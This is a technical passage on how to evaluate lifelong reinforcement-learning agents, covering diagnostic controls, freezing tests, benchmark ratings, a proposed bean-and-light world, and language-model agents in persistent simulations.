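The last fraction is how much more likely the result is under A than under B. For a low score in a very hard world, it is close to 1, so the odds barely change. A useful control produces a result for which the fraction is much larger or smaller than 1. Suppose an experimenter gives a failing agent a new network and changes nothing else. If the old network had lost its plasticity, the new one might have a 0.8 probability of learning. If the problem was weak exploration, the new network would probably explore just as badly, and its probability of learning might be 0.1. If the new network does learn, even odds become 8 to 1 in favour of lost plasticity.

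### Finding the cause of a bad score

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak exploration | Put the agent where the rewards are, or add random resets | It learns once it gets there |
| Poor memory | Show the agent the fact it would have to remember | Its score rises |
| Long delay before reward | Reward the intermediate steps | It learns the whole sequence |
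| Unsuitable settings | Tune on separate lives | The new settings also work in fresh lives |
| Loss of plasticity | Give the agent a new network | The new network learns faster |
| Forgetting | Bring back an old condition | The score starts lower than it ended last time |

Some of these causes are hard to tell apart. An agent that reads a sign at the entrance of a maze needs memory to turn the right way at the far end. If it has to make a detour to read the sign, it must also learn that the detour leads to a reward much later. Meinert and colleagues point to tests by Ni and colleagues that use T-shaped mazes to vary these two demands separately.

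Replacing the network with a new one can also give misleading results, because it may restore random behaviour as well as plasticity. In Slippery Ant, resetting only the spread of PPO's actions would be a cleaner first step. Another test of plasticity is to introduce the same unfamiliar task at different points in training. Meinert and colleagues cite an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues that did this with CLEAR, the method that mixes old and new experience. CLEAR learned the task at about the same rate however late it was introduced.

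A lower score on an old task doesn't always mean the agent has forgotten it. Kessler and colleagues studied tasks where the same observation calls for different actions, so an agent may still have the old skill but use the wrong one. They kept a separate output head for each policy and used the reward to pick one during testing. If switching to the right head restores the score immediately, the agent hadn't forgotten the skill.

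*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found forgetting in all three types of agent it tested and takes this as a sign that they are too plastic. One type forgot even though it learned a model of how its environment works, which might have carried over from task to task. The paper suggests that this agent's policy was still specific to each task. An experimenter could check this by testing the model's predictions on an old task separately from the policy's actions.

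A score also depends on when it is measured. When training on a new task begins, performance on old ones can drop sharply and then partly recover, which researchers call the stability gap. An experimenter who tests only at the end of each task will miss it.

An agent may also have several faults at once. If it explores badly and remembers badly, fixing only one of these may do nothing, so a control that fails to help doesn't rule out the cause it was meant to test. Six possible fixes can be combined in 2⁶ = 64 ways. With ten runs per combination and a week per run, as for SAC in AgarCL's full game, testing them all would take one machine more than 12 years. This is a strong practical reason to use mini-games and small grids, where the same experiment is feasible.

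### What does a drop after freezing prove?

To test whether continued learning contributed to a good score, experimenters freeze a copy of the agent so that it stops learning, then compare it with the original. If the copy earns less, this agent was relying on learning at the age when they froze the copy.

Even if a learner's reward drops when it is frozen, some other fixed policy might still be good enough. In the berry world, freezing the learner wipes out its average reward, yet the fixed rule of changing colour after a bad berry earns more than the learner. We can conclude that a world requires learning only if the learner beats the best fixed policy available to an agent of its kind, including policies that use memory.

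The absence of a drop is ambiguous too, because an agent that has lost all plasticity behaves just like its frozen copy.

| | Learner does well | Learner does badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen copy does worse** | The agent relies on learning | The agent is learning, but not well enough |
| **Frozen copy does as well** | A fixed policy has been enough so far | The agent may have stopped learning |

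If the copy does better, learning is doing harm, as it did to PPO in Swimmer without resets.

Four further controls make the comparison more informative.

Researchers can freeze copies of an agent at several ages. If older copies last longer than younger ones, the agent may be approaching a fixed policy that would eventually be good enough. Mohamed and colleagues froze PPO at two ages in AgarCL. Tang and colleagues froze their agents in Forager only once, after 5 million steps. The mushrooms' values switch every 250,000 steps, so the twentieth phase had just ended, and the copies started with habits suited to that phase. Freezing agents in the middle of a phase as well would show how much this mattered.

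**The frozen agent should have a memory.** In Forager, the frozen copies of RTU-PPO and of the agents with a reward trace earned more than the other frozen copies, though freezing made them worse too. A stricter test would also train the agent beforehand on many schedules of change, so it could learn a general rule for adapting.

A small network may have to keep learning only because it can't hold two habits at once. Experimenters can check this by testing larger networks. If the gap between learner and copy shrinks as the network grows, the need to keep learning came from the agent's size. In the kind of benchmark that *Position* recommends, a gap would remain at any size. Experimenters have to tune each size separately, or a badly tuned large network will make the small one look better than it is.

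In a world without resets, a frozen copy's mistakes accumulate. In AgarCL, a copy that lets its rivals grow soon faces a more dangerous arena than the learner does. The experimenter can then switch the copy's learning back on. If the copy recovers, the lack of learning was probably what held it back. If it doesn't, the experimenter can put the same frozen policy back into a version of the arena saved at the moment of freezing. Good results there would mean that the policy still works but the later arena has become too hard for it.

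The experimenter also has to decide exactly what to freeze in the copy. Stopping the agent's random exploratory actions as well as its learning gives the copy an unfair advantage, while stopping its memory from updating puts it at an unfair disadvantage.

### How far does a result reach?

Every experiment ends, so none can show that an agent will keep learning forever. An experiment may also miss a common failure. If one agent in ten collapses within 10 million steps, a set of 30 runs will contain no collapse about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Even 30 runs without a collapse give little information about the next 10 million steps. The first agents in Jelly Bean World, for example, improved for a million steps before they got stuck.

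A high average score can hide forgetting if old conditions never return. If an agent meets ten different conditions once each, for 1,000 steps at a time, and needs 100 steps to master each one, it gets the same score whether or not it remembers the earlier ones. Remembering a condition would save it those 100 steps only if the condition came back. If the conditions never return, forgetting them does no harm, but the experiment can't show that the agent retains what it learns.

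What a score shows also depends on how the agent was developed before the test. Meinert and colleagues note that a developer could train an agent on thousands of worlds from a benchmark's public generator and then give it a single life in a new one. Keeping the test worlds secret prevents the agent from memorising them, but doesn't reveal whether it has learned something general or only patterns specific to that generator. Meinert and colleagues therefore want all earlier training and tuning to be reported. They also want researchers to report how fast the agent learns within the test life separately from the resources used to develop it.

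Results from a small grid may not carry over to a rich world. PT-DQN's advantage in Jelly Bean World didn't carry over even to Forager, another grid of items to collect. A grid with simplified images and a few actions also leaves out most of what makes seeing and moving hard for robots. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that Forager is neither realistic nor of commercial interest. A small world is better for finding out why a method works than for predicting how well it will work elsewhere.

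A rich world can be too hard to serve as a test. If every method scores close to zero, their ranking is mostly noise, so Mohamed and colleagues had to make food more plentiful before they could compare frozen and learning agents. A world can also become too easy. Meinert and colleagues say a benchmark has reached its ceiling once an agent can handle every variation without taking in further experience.

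### Ten abilities in one agent

A good score is also no evidence for abilities that the world didn't call for. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that they would like a lifelong agent to have:

1. It learns during one uninterrupted life, without task labels or resets.
2. It keeps useful abilities and stays able to learn new ones.
3. It works within fixed limits on storage, network size and computation.
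4. It organises its computation in levels and uses more of it on harder problems.
5. It controls its own sensing, such as where to look and how closely.
6. It remembers things for life, and can credit an action whose result comes much later.
7. It learns useful things before they bring any reward.
8. It predicts what its actions would lead to and keeps those predictions up to date.
9. It weighs delays, competing goals and risks, and can change how it weighs them.
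10. It builds plans from reusable parts and can keep several plans going at once.

The first item sets the conditions for testing the rest. Items 3 to 5 depend on how the system works inside, so we can't establish them from behaviour alone.

Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten abilities in one agent, though they reviewed a representative selection of work rather than all of it. Their list is also longer than earlier lists of five and seven, which makes such a gap more likely. They don't offer it as a definition, because they consider the ten abilities neither necessary nor sufficient for lifelong learning. The gap still matters because abilities can interfere with each other. An agent might pass a memory test and a planning test in separate experiments, but lose the first ability while acquiring the second.

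They also rated existing benchmarks on the three conditions in the first item. The ratings apply to particular published experiments, since the same software can run with or without resets. These are some of them:

| Benchmark | No task labels or boundaries | No resets | Learns while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | No | No | Yes |
| COOM | No | No | Yes |
| CORA | Yes, with CLEAR | No | Yes |
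| MineRL | Yes | No | Yes |
| EARL | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Lifelong Hopper and Ant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jelly Bean World, with PT-DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AgarCL | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lifelong Hopper and Ant are simulated robots that have to match a target speed. The target changes while they run, and they are never reset. Their agents get some help, including a stock of earlier experience and the formula for the reward.

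An experiment can meet all three conditions and still leave some abilities untested. The Forager experiments, for example, don't test whether an agent can recall something after a long delay.

Naik and colleagues had discussed tasks with very long episodes, and Meinert and colleagues conclude from this example that the label "episode" alone doesn't show whether a boundary matters to the agent. A boundary matters if the agent or its learning algorithm uses the signal that marks it, or if the reset restores an earlier state, lets the agent sample the same situation again or erases the results of its actions. Saving a run of 10 million steps as ten separate files doesn't create ten episodes in this sense. But secretly refilling the world with food every million steps changes the experiment, even if the run is logged as a single episode.

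### A proposed world of beans and sunlight

Meinert and colleagues propose a benchmark that would test several of the ten properties in one life. It builds on Jelly Bean World. An agent walks over an endless grid, sees the 25 by 25 squares around it and can carry one bean. It has a reserve of satiety and a reserve of hydration. Both start at 100, fall by 0.1 per step and can drop as low as −100. The reward at each step is

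R = light + min(satiety, 0) + min(hydration, 0) − (10 after eating a bitter bean)

The light comes from bright bands that drift across the grid, and it adds between 0 and 1. An agent that stands still averages 0.5 from it, while one that follows a bright band can get close to 1. There are four kinds of bean:

| Bean | Effect |
|---|---|
| Satiety | +3 satiety |
| Hydration | +10 hydration |
| Salty | +10 satiety now, −10 hydration ten steps later |
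| Bitter | −10 reward |

A satiety bean makes up for 30 steps of hunger and a salty bean for 100. The salty bean later causes a loss that one hydration bean exactly offsets, so it is a good choice for an agent that has a hydration bean ready and usually a bad one otherwise. To use it well, the agent has to remember what each bean does, predict the delayed loss, prepare for it, and leave the light for a while.

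The beans' effects never change, but their colours differ from region to region. Eaten beans don't grow back, so the agent has to move on and eventually meets new colours. If it later returns to a region, or finds a colour it has met before in a new region, the experimenter can see whether it remembers what it learned.

Because the agent starts with full reserves, the world can test whether it learns without reward. An agent that eats nothing takes 1,000 steps to use up its reserves, and until then changes in satiety or hydration don't affect its reward. If it has still learned what each kind of bean restores, it can respond correctly to its first shortage. Measuring this cleanly would require a matched agent that hadn't eaten those beans earlier, but the proposal doesn't include one.

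The total reward would be a poor summary of such a life because it would mostly reflect how long the agent had gone hungry or thirsty. An agent with both reserves at −100 loses 200 points per step, and the light can offset at most 1 of them. Meinert and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately, including reward from light, the length of each shortage, the use of salty beans with and without preparation, and the results when old colours return.

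They haven't yet compared agents in this world or decided how long a run should last. In their view, failure may show that an agent's abilities don't work together, while success supports only narrow claims about each measurement. But interpreting a failure here requires the same controls as anywhere else, because an agent that never uses salty beans well may have forgotten their effect, failed to predict it or eaten too few to learn it.

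### Language models in worlds that persist

Meinert and colleagues expect that a large enough agent built on a language model could already solve their benchmark. They would accept this as valid behaviour but weak evidence of lifelong learning, because the model might have learned most of the solution in training, before the test. The same doubt applies to recent tests of language models in persistent settings.

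*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when business conditions turned bad. A human player had prepared by building up cash, which peaked at more than $150 million. Among the models, only Qwen3.5-9B built a comparable reserve, which peaked at $100.2 million, and survived the downturn. Most of the others stayed near the $15 million they started with.

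The paper concludes that current language-model agents can't yet plan ahead for such shifts. This finding is more about foresight than learning, since an agent facing its first downturn has no earlier one to learn from. It is unclear whether Qwen3.5-9B foresaw the downturn, because a habit of saving would have produced the same result. An experimenter could distinguish foresight from habit by giving some companies early warning signs and others none.

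Skyfall AI's MORPHEUS platform simulates business operations that never reset. It injects faults such as missing data, and it changes the fault rate and customer demand at fixed times without telling the agent. Skyfall's researchers took Qwen3-14B, a language model that had learned the basics from a stronger model's examples, and trained it further inside the simulation with four methods, including plain PPO and EWC. No method was best throughout, and all stayed far below the theoretical maximum.

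That maximum assumes no failures, the lowest possible cost and full output. Probably no agent could reach it in a world that keeps injecting faults, so part of the gap isn't due to weaknesses in the agents. PPO generally adapted only to the first set of conditions. This looks like loss of plasticity, but the later conditions may have been harder. Starting a fresh copy of the model in the later conditions would help separate the two explanations.

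Sometimes a world persists because resetting it is inconvenient. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains an agent to operate mobile phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. After each task, the system only returns to the home screen, so changed files and copied text can remain for the next task. No local reset can undo a social media post. The developers welcome this persistence as practice for real use, but they still reset the phones fully from time to time because leftovers could make a limited set of tasks trivial. For instance, an agent told to create a folder would succeed without doing anything if the folder already existed from an earlier attempt. In a persistent world, a rising score can therefore come from the agent's earlier work instead of from better skills.

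*AgentOdyssey*, by Zhang, Wen and colleagues, uses a program to generate open-ended text games for agents that learn while in use. The games are meant to test how well an agent explores, learns new facts and skills, remembers past events and makes long-term plans. A newly generated game is less likely to resemble something in the model's training data, which makes it easier to tell learning from prior knowledge.

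### Do notes count as learning?

A language model can adapt without any change to its weights, by using the text in its context or notes that it stores elsewhere. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, count both as continual learning. They distinguish three levels:

- In-context learning lasts for one session and then disappears.
- Storage-based learning uses notes or other records that remain available in later sessions.
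- Parameter-based learning changes the system itself, for example its weights.

They describe a system's behaviour as p(output | z, x), where x is the current input and z is everything the system carries over from the past, including earlier conversation, notes and weights. They call a system frozen only if z never changes. This is stricter than the usual meaning in reinforcement learning, where a frozen agent may still have a working memory. By their definition, an agent following the berry rule of switching after a bad berry isn't frozen, because it has to remember which colour it ate last and whether that berry was bad.

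Meinert and colleagues are stricter about context. They argue that reasoning with a fixed model and a temporary context isn't continual learning in itself, because nothing lasting changes. But they accept updates to an agent's memory as a form of learning, so an agent may learn a general way of adapting and then use it with fixed weights, as long as new evidence can still change its lasting memory and later behaviour.

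The two groups therefore agree about lasting notes but disagree about a context that disappears. In a life without sessions, the disagreement is about whether the context can hold the agent's whole life. A context of a million tokens (word fragments) holds 10,000 steps at 100 tokens per step, while the longer Forager experiments ran for 10 million steps. An agent that runs for more steps than its context can hold has to choose what to write down and what to drop, as any small agent must in a big world.

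An experimenter can test whether the notes help by comparing the agent with two copies of it. One copy keeps its notes but can't add to them, and the other starts with none. If the first copy falls behind the original, the agent was relying on new notes. If the second does as well as the original from the start, the agent didn't need the notes, and its good score came from abilities the model already had.
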